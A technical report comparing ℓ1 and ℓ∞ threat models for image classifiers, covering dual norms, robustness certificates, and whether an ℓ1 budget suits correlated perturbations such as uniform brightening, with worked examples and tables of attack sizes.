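# ℓ1 threat models for image classifiers when changes to different features are correlated

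## What are an ℓ1 threat model and a robustness certificate?

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns one score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Each number is a feature, one colour value of one pixel. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour images, has d = 3,072 features. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of methods for proving robustness, treats a classifier as a map from points of the cube [0,1]^d to C real numbers, where C is the number of classes.

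An adversarial perturbation is a vector δ, with one entry per feature, added to an image x to make the classifier mislabel it, usually while a person still sees the same object. The perturbed input x + δ is called an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates adversarial examples against the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to construct them for neural networks by following the gradient of the classifier's output.

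A threat model is the set of perturbations that an analyst assumes an attacker can make. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) defines this set using a function that assigns a size to every perturbation and a threshold ε that the size may not exceed. A classifier is robust at an input x if its answer stays the same for every perturbation in the set. Most work on images measures size by the largest change to any single feature. Behl and co-authors suggested in 2021 that the sum of all the changes could be appropriate when changes to different features are correlated.

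### Norms and balls

Both of these sizes are norms. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reproduces the general definition, in which the ℓp norm of δ is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|^p over all features. With p = 1, this is the sum of the absolute changes, written ‖δ‖1. With p = 2, it is Euclidean length. For p = ∞, the norm is instead the largest absolute entry, ‖δ‖∞. The ℓ1 ball of radius ε contains every δ with ‖δ‖1 ≤ ε, and the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls are defined the same way.

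For an image with only two features and ε = 0.1, the allowed changes can be drawn on a plane, with the change to the first feature on the horizontal axis and the change to the second on the vertical axis. The ℓ∞ ball is a square with corners at (±0.1, ±0.1). The ℓ1 ball is a diamond inside it whose corners touch the midpoints of the square's sides, and the ℓ2 ball is a circle between the two. At a corner of the square, both features have changed by the full 0.1. The diamond excludes these corners because the ℓ1 threat model limits the sum of the absolute changes to 0.1. An attacker who changes the first feature by 0.1 therefore cannot change the second, and one who changes both equally can change each by at most 0.05.

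The diamond has half the area of the square. With d features, the ℓ1 ball, also called a cross-polytope, fills a fraction 1/d! of the ℓ∞ ball, which is less than one part in three million for ten features. The ℓ1 ball has 2d corners, where only one feature changes, while the ℓ∞ ball has 2^d corners, where every feature changes by the maximum.

The standard inequalities between norms, listed for example in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), combine to give

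‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖1 ≤ d‖δ‖∞.

The left half holds because the largest change is one of the terms in the sum, with equality when only one feature changes. The right half holds because the sum has d terms and none exceeds the largest, with equality when every feature changes by the same amount. So the ℓ1 ball of radius ε fits inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, but an ℓ1 ball needs a radius of at least dε to contain that ℓ∞ ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072.

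### What the attacker gains: dual norms

The most effective attacks also differ between the two balls, as a linear score shows. Let the score be w·x, the sum of each feature times its weight, and let a positive score mean class A and a negative one class B. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The maximum of w·δ over all δ of norm at most ε is ε times the dual norm of w. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, states that the dual of any ℓp norm is the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are therefore dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

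The damage under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 limits can be worked out without the general theorem. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every feature by the full ε, each in the direction that does damage, so the total damage is ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖1. Under an ℓ1 limit, the changes to all features must add up to at most ε in absolute value, and each unit of change to feature i does up to |wᵢ| of damage. The attacker therefore does the most damage by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight, for a total of ε‖w‖∞.

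With w = (3, −1, 2) and the input x = (0.4, 0.7, 0.2), the score is 1.2 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.9, so the answer is class A. An ℓ∞ attacker lowers the first and third features by ε and raises the second by ε. The score falls by 3ε + ε + 2ε = 6ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.9/6 = 0.15. An ℓ1 attacker lowers only the first feature by ε, so the score falls by 3ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.9/3 = 0.3. An ℓ2 attacker changes all three features in proportion to their weights, and the score reaches zero at about ε = 0.24. Each of these thresholds is the exact distance from x to the boundary between the classes, measured in that attacker's norm.

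*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the ℓ∞ half of this calculation to explain why classifiers with high-dimensional inputs are so fragile. If the d weights have average magnitude m, the score can move by εmd, which grows with the number of features even though no single feature changes by more than ε. The paper's logistic regression, a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% after the worst ℓ∞ change with ε = 0.25. Under an ℓ1 limit of ε, the score can move by ε times the largest weight magnitude, so extra features increase the possible change only if one of them has a larger weight magnitude.

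The same duality determines which penalty on the weights matches each threat model. In ℓ∞-adversarial logistic regression, the search for the worst perturbation of radius c can be replaced by a term c‖w‖1 in the training loss (*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, 2026). Against an ℓ1 attacker, the matching penalty is on the largest weight by magnitude, which favours many weights of equal size. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) tested this penalty in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, using filters for spam and malicious PDF files and an attacker who changed as few words or keywords as possible. Of the linear classifiers they compared, the one with this penalty lost accuracy most slowly.

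Neural networks are not linear, so for them the rule is only a first-order approximation, with the gradient of the loss replacing w. This approximation is accurate enough for building attacks, but it cannot be used to prove how a network behaves across a whole ball.

### The pixel range and the units

On the usual scale, colour values lie in [0,1]. Those of x + δ must too, so an attacker can use only the part of the ball where every feature stays in that range. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) defines the conventional ℓ1 threat model for images this way. The restriction matters more for ℓ1 than the small radii of ℓ∞ attacks might suggest, because an ℓ1 attacker wants to move a few features a long way. In the example above, if the first feature started at 0.1, it could fall by only 0.1, and the attacker would have to use the rest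 of the budget on the feature with weight 2. A proof that covers the whole ball also covers this smaller set, though it may be stricter than necessary.

Interpreting a radius also requires knowing the scale of the inputs. Shirian and colleagues use ℓ1 budgets of 4 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, with values in [0,1]. For CIFAR-10, a budget of 4 can change four colour values from 0 to 1, or all 3,072 values by about a third of one step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file. Demontis and colleagues attacked images of handwritten digits with an ℓ1 budget of 2,000. Those images have 784 features, so the total change on a [0,1] scale cannot exceed 784. A budget of 2,000 makes sense only for grey levels from 0 to 255, and is equivalent to about 7.8 on the [0,1] scale.

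Preprocessing causes the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Goodfellow and colleagues report an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images that they had first transformed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the pixel range. If the red, green and blue values are divided by different constants before they enter the network, an ℓ1 ball in the network's coordinates allows larger changes to some of the original colours than to others.

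### Failed attacks and proofs

An attack is a search of the permitted set for an image that the classifier gets wrong. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the image a little in the direction that raises the classifier's loss and moves the result back into the permitted set if it has left. If the search finds a misclassified image, the classifier is not robust at that input. A failed search doesn't show that the classifier is robust, because it may have missed such an image.

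The second possibility has often turned out to be true. NIST reports that one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another group later defeated thirteen published defences. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) found that established ℓ1 attacks chose their steps without accounting for the pixel range. An attack that moved its candidates back into the ℓ1 ball and the pixel range together was stronger, and they used it to show that earlier papers had overestimated the ℓ1 robustness of their classifiers.

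A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the classifier's answer for a given input. It does not depend on how well anyone has searched for such a perturbation. The usual proof shows that the margin against every other class, which is the score of the classifier's answer minus the score of that class, stays above zero over the entire set. For the linear score above, the dual norm shows that the score of 0.9 can fall by at most 3ε under an ℓ1 limit of ε, so the answer cannot change for any ε below 0.3.

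For a network, a certificate of the same kind can be computed with little work from a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how much the outputs can change per unit of change in the input. If the highest score exceeds the next highest by a margin m, and inputs and outputs are both measured in the ℓp norm, Luo and colleagues prove that no perturbation smaller than m / (2^(1−1/p) L) can change the answer. This radius is m/L for ℓ1 and m/(2L) for ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ formula has the extra factor of 2 because a perturbation of size ε may lower the highest score by Lε and also raise another by Lε, whereas under ℓ1 the two changes together can total at most Lε. The constant L also differs between the two norms, so the ℓ1 radius is not necessarily larger. In practice, the value of L that can be computed for an ordinary network tends to be far too large, which makes the certified radius tiny.

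The certified radius is the largest ε for which a method proves that the classifier's answer stays the same within ℓ1 distance ε of an input. It depends on the method as well as the classifier. If the nearest wrong answer lies at ℓ1 distance 0.3, one method may correctly certify a radius of 0.25 and another, also correctly, only 0.02.

A certificate also guarantees only that the classifier's answer is stable. A classifier that is confidently wrong at x can be certified to stay wrong all around it (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). Researchers therefore report verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the method certifies at a stated ε. This is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a better attack can only reduce it (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness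 Still Worthwhile?*). Suppose that a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, that a method certifies 620 of these, and that attacks succeed on another 150. The true robust accuracy is between 62% and 75%, because the status of the remaining 130 correctly labeled images is unknown.

A complete method would settle those 130, because it fails to certify an input only when a perturbation that changes the answer exists. An incomplete method may also fail because its bounds are loose. Deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the common units that replace negative values with zero, so every known algorithm has a worst-case running time that grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee to certify a fixed fraction of the true radius on every network.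 Incomplete methods still work on many networks, particularly those whose training has made them easy to certify.

Certificates also differ in how certain they are. A deterministic method never certifies an input that is not robust, while a probabilistic method may do so with a small probability that the user fixes in advance, such as 0.1%. The main probabilistic method is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority answer. Its certificate applies to this majority vote, not to the underlying network. The certificate can be wrong because the vote shares are estimated from a finite sample. Sampling is slow enough that, according to Mangal and colleagues, researchers typically evaluate such methods on 1% of the ImageNet validation images. However, smoothing scales further than other methods. In the survey by Li and colleagues, complete methods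 scale only to CIFAR-10, and incomplete methods without smoothing scale only to a reduced version of ImageNet. Smoothing scales to the full ImageNet, and one variant, which covers only ℓ1 changes, does so with a deterministic certificate.

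## Does an ℓ1 ball suit correlated changes better than an ℓ∞ ball?

The suggestion that it does comes from one sentence in the closing discussion of *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* (2021). Harkirat Singh Behl (printed as Harkirat Singh), Kumar and colleagues write that ℓ1 robustness "could be an appropriate threat model when perturbations of different features are correlated". The paper presents a faster way to prove robustness and doesn't argue for this suggestion. Its ℓ1 experiments count how many test images the method can certify, with ε = 0.35 for handwritten digits and 0.2 or 0.5 for CIFAR-10. They don't compare correlated changes with uncorrelated ones. The closest the paper comes to giving a reason is a remark just before the suggestion, that verification has mostly dealt with ℓ∞ changes while real attacks often involve more drastic ones.

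Behl (2021) repeats the sentence word for word in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Automated and Verified Deep Learning*. In the final chapter, Behl considers extending the method to other kinds of network layer and to ℓ∞ perturbations, but does not return to correlation.

An ℓ1 ball suits correlated changes better than an ℓ∞ ball if "correlated" means only that the limit on one feature's change depends on the changes to the others, since an ℓ∞ ball limits each feature separately. In statistics the word has a narrower meaning, and positively correlated features tend to rise and fall together, as they do when an image brightens. An ℓ1 ball fits changes like that, spread over a whole image, worse than an ℓ∞ ball does.

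### The case for a shared budget

An ℓ∞ ball limits the change to each feature separately, so it includes every case in which all the features reach their limits at once in the most damaging directions. If a large change to one feature leaves less room for changes elsewhere in practice, most of those extreme cases never occur, and a classifier trained to withstand them may lose accuracy unnecessarily. An ℓ1 ball excludes them because it limits the sum of the absolute changes across all features.

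Researchers in robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up under the worst case in a set of possible data errors, made this argument well before 2021. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) call a set of errors uncoupled if it limits each feature separately and coupled if it imposes joint constraints across features. They recommend coupled sets to users who know more about the noise and want a less conservative worst case. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) still distinguishes between coupled and uncoupled sets.

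The setting is linear regression on a table with one column per feature, where an error vector δᵢ corrupts column i. If each column's error can have size up to c, the worst case adds c times the sum of the absolute weights to the regression's objective. This is the penalty in Lasso, a widely used method that sets many weights to zero. If the sizes of the column errors can instead total at most l, the added penalty is l times the largest absolute weight. For a linear classifier, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attackers produce these same two penalties, respectively.

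*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, another paper from the same year, comes close to the wording of the 2021 suggestion. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained to leave a wide margin between two classes. Here the errors affect whole training samples, and a "box-type" set limits each sample's error separately. The three authors object that such a set allows the worst error in many samples at once. They want sets in which the errors "may be meaningfully taken to be correlated", by which they mean any set that is not a box. One of their examples gives the samples a shared budget by limiting the total size of their errors to c. If Singh and colleagues used "correlated" in this sense, their suggestion is sound but adds little to the definition of an ℓ1 ball.

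However, the same paper also uses the word in its ordinary sense, which leads to the opposite conclusion. Its introduction criticises box sets because they allow a correlated disturbance to skew all the data in one direction. It recommends limiting the total instead, to reduce "the possibility of highly correlated disturbance". In this sense, a shared budget suits errors that are unlikely to be strongly correlated.

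In their main theorem, Xu and colleagues consider training data that no linear classifier can separate perfectly. They prove that training produces the same classifier whether an adversary can divide a total disturbance of c among all the samples or can disturb only one sample, by up to c. Similarly, the worst attack on a linear score under an ℓ1 limit changes only one feature, so a score protected against single-feature changes within that limit is protected against the whole ball.

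Xu and colleagues define the coupled sets in the regression paper by constraints on the sizes of the errors in different columns. These constraints can rule out large errors in two columns at once, but they cannot require the errors in two columns to have the same sign. An ℓ1 ball has the same limitation, because reversing the sign of any feature's change does not affect the sum of absolute changes.

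### Dependence without correlation

The correlation between two random quantities is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when above-average values of one tend to accompany above-average values of the other. A ball is a set, so defining correlations on it requires choosing a probability distribution. The simplest choice is the uniform distribution, in which regions of equal volume are equally likely.

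Let X be a uniform random point in the ℓ1 ball, with coordinates X₁ to X_d. Replacing X₁ with −X₁ leaves the ball and the distribution unchanged, so the average of X₁X₂ equals its own negative and must be zero. The average of each coordinate is zero for the same reason, so any two coordinates are uncorrelated. The same argument applies to the ℓ∞ ball, whose coordinates are also independent.

In the ℓ1 ball, changes to different features are dependent because they share a budget. Knowing the size of one change helps predict the size of another, but knowing its sign doesn't help predict the other's sign.

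The correlation between the sizes follows from a short argument. Take ε = 1 and write Yᵢ for |Xᵢ|. The sizes Y₁ to Y_d are uniformly distributed over all sets of non-negative numbers whose sum is at most 1. Now let Y₀ be the unused part of the budget, 1 − (Y₁ + … + Y_d). The d + 1 numbers Y₀ to Y_d always add up to exactly 1, and their joint distribution stays the same if any of them trade places. They therefore all have the same variance v, and every pair has the same covariance c. Because their sum is constant, its covariance with Y₁ is zero:

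0 = Cov(Y₁, Y₀ + Y₁ + … + Y_d) = v + dc.

Hence c = −v/d, and the correlation between the sizes of any two changes is c/v = −1/d.

For two features this is −0.5. For the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image it is about −0.0003, so under a uniform distribution the change to one feature hardly affects the change to another. The budget still limits the total change across all features, but a single feature typically uses too little of it to constrain another much.

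Wojtaszczyk (2009), in *A simpler proof of the negative association property for absolute values*, proves a stronger version of the negative relationship. For a uniform point in any generalised Orlicz ball, a family that includes the ℓp balls, the absolute values of the coordinates are negatively associated. This means that an increasing function of one group of them and an increasing function of any non-overlapping group never have a positive covariance. *The negative association property for the absolute values of random variables* (2008) contains an earlier proof and a contrasting result about the signed coordinates. Among bodies that share the ℓ1 ball's symmetry under changes of sign, only a rescaled cube has negatively associated signed coordinates, and there they are independent.

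An ℓ1 ball does not naturally describe features that change together. If perturbations are drawn uniformly from the ball, the signs of the changes are unrelated, and if their sizes are related, larger changes to some features go with smaller changes to the others. When an image brightens, however, large changes to some features come with large changes to the rest.

This does not settle the question, because an attacker does not choose perturbations at random. The attacker can use any perturbation in the threat model's set, including those that raise all features by the same amount, and a certificate covers them all. The choice of ball for a given kind of change should depend on how large each ball must be to contain that change, and on what else a ball of that size contains.

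### Brightening every pixel

The brightness and Gaussian calculations below are original to this report. They use colour values between 0 and 1, so one step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file is 1/255.

Suppose that all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image rise by one step of 1/255, with none already at its maximum. The largest change is about 0.004, and the changes sum to about 12. Nobody would notice this change, but it lies far outside the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.5, the largest that Singh and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. That ball permits a uniform brightening of only about one twenty-fourth of a step, which an ordinary image file cannot record. If the changes must be whole steps, the ball allows at most 127 of the 3,072 values to rise by one step each.

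An ℓ1 ball of radius 12.05 contains the one-step brightening, but it also allows an attacker to move 12 colour values from 0 to 1, which turns four pixels from black to white. For a brightening of ten steps, which is still mild, the radius must be about 120, and the ball then contains changes that turn 40 of the image's 1,024 pixels from black to white. The ℓ∞ ball for the same brightening has a radius of ten steps, or 0.04. It also contains many changes besides brightening, such as patterns in which some values rise by ten steps and their neighbours fall by ten, but no value can move by more than ten steps.

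So the ℓ∞ ball is better than the ℓ1 ball for covering brightness changes without admitting much larger changes to individual pixels, but it is still a crude description of them. Uniform brightening varies only in amount, so the permitted changes form a line segment in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Both balls also contain an enormous number of changes that have nothing to do with brightness.

There is also a reason to permit a larger total change when features change together than when they change independently. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) builds on this idea by replacing separate changes to each feature with a single function applied to all of them, so that two pixels with the same colour before the attack still have the same colour afterwards. Because edges and shading survive, even a large change of this kind may be imperceptible. If the function adds 0.1 to every value, the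 ℓ∞ size is 0.1 and the ℓ1 size is 307, again assuming that no value exceeds its maximum. A small ℓ1 ball therefore excludes all but the faintest changes of this kind.

Muthukumar and colleagues make a related objection to every threat model based on an ℓp norm. They took a photograph of a rose hip and applied noise, motion blur and a change of saturation, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255, almost the full range. The fruit remained recognisable in all three. A fourth perturbation of the same ℓ∞ size changed what the image showed. An ℓ∞ ball of any radius therefore includes all four changes or none of them. The shape of a norm ball determines how far it extends in each direction, and moving from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 changes that shape without aligning it with brightness, blur or any other pattern found in real images.

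The advantage of ℓ∞ for uniform brightening also carries over to certificates. For some classifier and image, let r∞ be the exact ℓ∞ distance to the nearest image with a different answer, and r₁ the exact ℓ1 distance. Since the ℓ1 norm of a change is never more than d times its ℓ∞ norm,

r₁ ≤ d·r∞, and therefore r₁/d ≤ r∞.

The left side of the second inequality is the largest uniform brightening that a perfect ℓ1 certificate can cover, and the right side is the largest that a perfect ℓ∞ certificate can cover. This holds for every classifier, linear or not. An ℓ1 certificate can cover a larger uniform brightening than an ℓ∞ certificate only if the method used for ℓ∞ certifies a radius well below the true one.

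The three-feature classifier with weights (3, −1, 2) and a score of 0.9 has exact radii of 0.3 for ℓ1 and 0.15 for ℓ∞. If all three features fall by t, the score falls by 3t − t + 2t = 4t, so, ignoring the limits of the pixel range, the predicted class stays the same for any t below 0.225. The ℓ∞ certificate guarantees this up to 0.15, and the ℓ1 certificate only up to 0.3/3 = 0.1. Both underestimate how much uniform darkening the classifier can withstand, because they also cover other changes, such as raising the second feature while lowering the others.

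### Changes with a chosen correlation

Uniform brightening is an extreme case, in which all features move in perfect agreement. Intermediate cases need a distribution whose correlation can vary. Suppose that the changes δ₁ to δ_d are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ, and that every pair has correlation ρ between 0 and 1. One way to generate them is

δᵢ = σ(√ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·Eᵢ),

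where Z is a standard Gaussian shared by all the features and each Eᵢ is a separate one. With ρ = 0 the features change independently. With ρ = 1 they all change by the same random amount σZ.

The expected ℓ1 norm does not depend on ρ. It is the sum of the expected values of |δᵢ|, and each δᵢ has the same Gaussian distribution for every ρ. The expected absolute value of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, so the expected ℓ1 norm is always dσ√(2/π).

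The expected ℓ∞ norm does depend on ρ. For two features, it can be found exactly by writing the larger of |δ₁| and |δ₂| as

(|δ₁ + δ₂| + |δ₁ − δ₂|)/2.

The sum and the difference are both Gaussian, with standard deviations σ√(2 + 2ρ) and σ√(2 − 2ρ). The expected ℓ∞ norm is therefore σ(√(1+ρ) + √(1−ρ))/√π, which falls from 1.13σ at ρ = 0 to 0.80σ at ρ = 1.

The maximum over independent changes grows with the number of features, because each feature adds another chance of an unusually big change, but correlated features provide fewer separate chances. Given Z, the changes are independent, so all d of them stay below a threshold c in size with probability g(Z)^d, where g(Z) is the probability for one feature. The average of g(Z)^d over Z is at least the d-th power of the average of g(Z), which is the probability if the changes were independent. Positively correlated changes are therefore at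 least as likely as independent ones to all stay below c, for any c. An inequality that Zbyněk Šidák proved in 1968 extends this from the comparison with ρ = 0 to every increase in ρ.

A threat model should contain nearly all of the changes expected in use, so comparing averages is not enough. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor recommend setting the error limit in their regression problem in a similar way, so that the error has only a small probability of exceeding it. The table gives approximate values for the 3,072 features of CIFAR-10, in multiples of σ, including the radius each ball needs to contain 95% of the random changes.

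| Correlation ρ | Mean ℓ1 norm | ℓ1 radius for 95% | Mean ℓ∞ norm | ℓ∞ radius for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,450 | 2,500 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 2,450 | 4,300 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 2,450 | 5,700 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2,450 | 6,000 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

As the correlation rises from 0 to 1, the necessary ℓ∞ radius falls by more than half, while the necessary ℓ1 radius grows 2.4 times. The mean ℓ1 norm stays constant, but its spread grows. When the features change independently, large and small changes balance out across the image and the total is almost the same every time, whereas when they change together, the total is large whenever Z is large. If the 2021 suggestion is read in its statistical sense, stronger correlation therefore requires a larger ℓ1 ball, which also allows larger changes to single pixels.

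These figures depend on the features having equal variances and equal correlations. Other correlation patterns would change the last three columns, but not the mean ℓ1 norm, which depends only on the individual variances. The signs of the correlations don't affect either norm if the pattern is consistent. For example, if half of the features rise whenever the other half fall, reversing the signs in one half makes all the features move together without changing either norm.

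A simpler approach is to generate the correlated changes directly. *Assessing Robustness of Machine Learning Models using Covariate Perturbations* (2024) does this for models that use tables of numeric variables. Its correlated perturbations preserve the relationship between two correlated variables around each data point, while its independent perturbations scatter around the point at random. The paper's robustness measure was smaller under independent perturbations than under correlated ones, but both ranked the three models tested in the same order. The difference was typically modest for small perturbations, but could be significant if a model used highly correlated variables. This method tests only a sample of perturbations, so it cannot prove robustness, but unlike the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, it represents the correlation.

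### Budget sets and their guarantee

The strongest precedent for a total limit is *The Price of Robustness* (2004), by the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim. They studied linear constraints with uncertain coefficients, such as a production plan whose material requirements are known only within a range. A box set protects the plan even if every coefficient takes its worst value, but this can make the plan very expensive. Bertsimas and Sim let the user choose a budget Γ that limits the total deviation.

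Their construction applies to a linear score in the same way. Let feature i deviate by up to εᵢ, and let zᵢ be its deviation as a fraction of that limit, so that zᵢ lies between −1 and 1. The box set contains all such combinations. The budget set adds the condition

|z₁| + … + |z_d| ≤ Γ.

The budgeted set is the part of an ℓ1 ball that lies inside an ℓ∞ ball. If the budget Γ is 0, no feature can change, and if Γ equals the number of features d, the set is the whole ℓ∞ ball. For a whole number Γ in between, the worst case for a linear score moves the Γ most damaging features to their limits and leaves the others unchanged.

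Bertsimas and Sim also proved that if the deviations are random, independent and symmetric around zero, the probability that they do more damage than the worst case in the budget set is at most exp(−Γ²/(2d)). With d = 3,072 and a budget of Γ = 169, this bound is below 1%. Protection against 169 features at their limits, or 5.5% of the total, is therefore enough to withstand such random changes to all 3,072 features in at least 99% of cases.

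The budget set gives this guarantee even though it doesn't contain the typical random change. If every feature moves to one of its two limits at random, the |zᵢ| sum to 3,072, about 18 times the budget of 169. The guarantee holds because independent changes mostly cancel in a linear score. With equal weights and equal limits ε, the total effect of 3,072 random changes has a standard deviation of about 55 times the effect of a single change, and the budget allows a total effect of about three times that standard deviation.

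Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet discuss a related guarantee that makes the same assumption. It applies to sets in which every |zᵢ| is at most 1 and the Euclidean length of z is at most some radius r. The probability of a violation is then at most exp(−r²/2), whatever the number of uncertain parameters, so a radius of about 3.03 limits it to 1%. The bound requires the coordinates to be independent, bounded and centred on zero. They point out that it is much tighter than a bound based on the probability that the random vector falls outside the set.

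Without independence, both guarantees can fail badly. Suppose the weights are still equal, but all the features move together, to their upper limits with probability one half and to their lower limits otherwise. Each feature on its own behaves exactly as before, but the changes no longer cancel, so in half of all cases the score falls by the full 3,072 units. A classifier whose margin is just enough for a budget of 169 is then wrong half the time, though the formula for independent changes gives a risk below 1%.

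This precedent is evidence against the 2021 suggestion if "correlated" has its statistical meaning. A small budget is safe in these results because the changes are independent, and it stops being safe when they are positively correlated. For correlated data, Bertsimas and Sim wrote the coefficients as combinations of independent factors and placed the budget on the factors instead of the coefficients.

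The probability bounds assume random changes, so they do not apply directly to adversarial examples. An adversary who knows the weights can choose 3,072 changes that all push the classifier toward an error, so none cancel out. An ℓ1 limit is then justified only if the adversary cannot exceed it.

### When a limit on the total is appropriate

For changes that follow a fixed pattern, the choice between the balls comes down to how concentrated the pattern is. Let u be the pattern and n(u) the sum of its absolute changes divided by the largest one. If k features change by equal amounts and the rest stay still, n(u) is k. An ℓ1 certificate of radius r₁ covers the pattern until its largest change reaches r₁/n(u), and an ℓ∞ certificate of radius r∞ covers it until that change reaches r∞. The ℓ1 certificate therefore covers more of the pattern exactly when

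n(u) < r₁/r∞.

In the three-feature example, r₁/r∞ = 0.3/0.15 = 2. The ℓ1 certificate covers larger changes to a single feature, and the ℓ∞ certificate covers larger equal changes to all three.

This condition does not involve correlation. When the red, green and blue values of one pixel increase together, their changes are perfectly correlated and n(u) is 3. When a whole CIFAR-10 image brightens uniformly, the changes are also perfectly correlated, but n(u) is 3,072. An ℓ1 ball can sensibly describe the first case because few features change. It fails for the second because many features change, which is also why it fails for faint independent noise over the whole image.

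The suggestion holds if something outside the model restricts the total change. An attacker may face a penalty that grows with every unit of change, whichever feature it affects. Or the features may be parts of a fixed whole, as in the text classifier in the paper by Singh and colleagues, whose input is the share of each vocabulary word in a recipe. Because the shares add up to one, a word can gain only if others lose. If all combinations of m shares are equally likely, the argument used above for the sizes gives a correlation of −1/(m − 1) between any two of them. Here the data impose a joint limit on the features, and the accompanying correlation is negative. Brightness that moves between neighbouring pixels obeys a similar constraint, since one pixel gains what another loses.

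When changes to different features are known to be positively correlated, the ℓ1 norm is better applied to the factors behind those changes. An ℓ1 budget on raw colour values cannot allow a large brightening while excluding large changes to individual pixels. If a few independent factors, such as overall brightness and colour balance, account for most of the changes, a budget on those factors can do both, with the brightening using little of it.

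## Which image attacks does an ℓ1 ball describe well?

An ℓ1 ball suits attacks that make large changes to a few features and leave the rest of the image unchanged. The simplest case is an attacker who can change only a few pixels but can give them any colour. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) points out that people can still recognise such images easily, whereas earlier work found that changing a single pixel badly degrades the performance of many image classifiers.

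An ℓ1 limit restricts the total size of the changes to an image, not the number of features changed. Moving one colour value from 0 to 1 uses one unit under either kind of limit. Moving it by 0.1 uses only 0.1 units under an ℓ1 limit, but still a full unit under a limit on the number of changed features. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) certifies classifiers for limits in between, which raise the size of each change to a power p between 0 and 1 before summing. With p = 1/2, a change of 0.1 uses about 0.32 units.

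The ℓ1 ball contains both changes concentrated in a few pixels and faint changes to the whole image, but the concentrated ones tend to be the most damaging, as they are for a linear score.

### Why the steepest step changes one feature

Projected gradient descent chooses each step as if the network were linear near the current image, with the loss gradient as the weights. Under an ℓ1 limit, the steepest step therefore changes only the feature with the largest absolute gradient, where a unit of change increases the loss most.

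For a linear score, repeating that step gives the best possible attack. But a network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the best feature for the current step may be a poor choice a few steps later. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found the attack very inefficient. A hundred steps can change at most 100 of the 3,072 features in a CIFAR-10 image.

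An earlier attack avoided this problem by changing many features at once and then undoing the small changes. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, search for the perturbation that minimises

c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖1 + ‖δ‖2²

while keeping every value of x + δ between 0 and 1. The term f falls as the wrong class that the attacker wants gains on the other classes, and c and β set the balance between the terms. Each step first follows the gradient of f and of the squared length, which can change every feature. If a feature now differs from its original value by β or less, it returns to that value. Otherwise it moves back towards it by β. Over many steps, only features that the gradient keeps pushing in the same direction stay changed.

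EAD is named after the elastic net, a regression method that uses the same two penalties. Chen and colleagues note that the elastic net can select a whole group of highly correlated features, which overcomes a weakness of Lasso, which uses only the ℓ1 penalty. In regression, correlated features are therefore a reason to add a second penalty to the ℓ1 norm.

Chen and colleagues compared EAD with attacks designed to keep the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ change small. The table gives the average sizes of the changes made by three attacks that always produced a randomly chosen wrong answer. The ratio approximates the concentration measure n(u) from the previous section, which is the sum of the changes divided by the largest one. It is not exact because it divides one average by another.

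| Attack | CIFAR-10: ℓ1 size | ℓ∞ size | Ratio | ImageNet: ℓ1 size | ℓ∞ size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated ℓ∞ steps | 33.3 | 0.018 | 1,850 | 864 | 0.010 | 86,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner (ℓ2) | 13.6 | 0.044 | 310 | 232 | 0.030 | 7,700 |
| EAD, smallest ℓ1 size | 6.1 | 0.170 | 36 | 41 | 0.293 | 140 |

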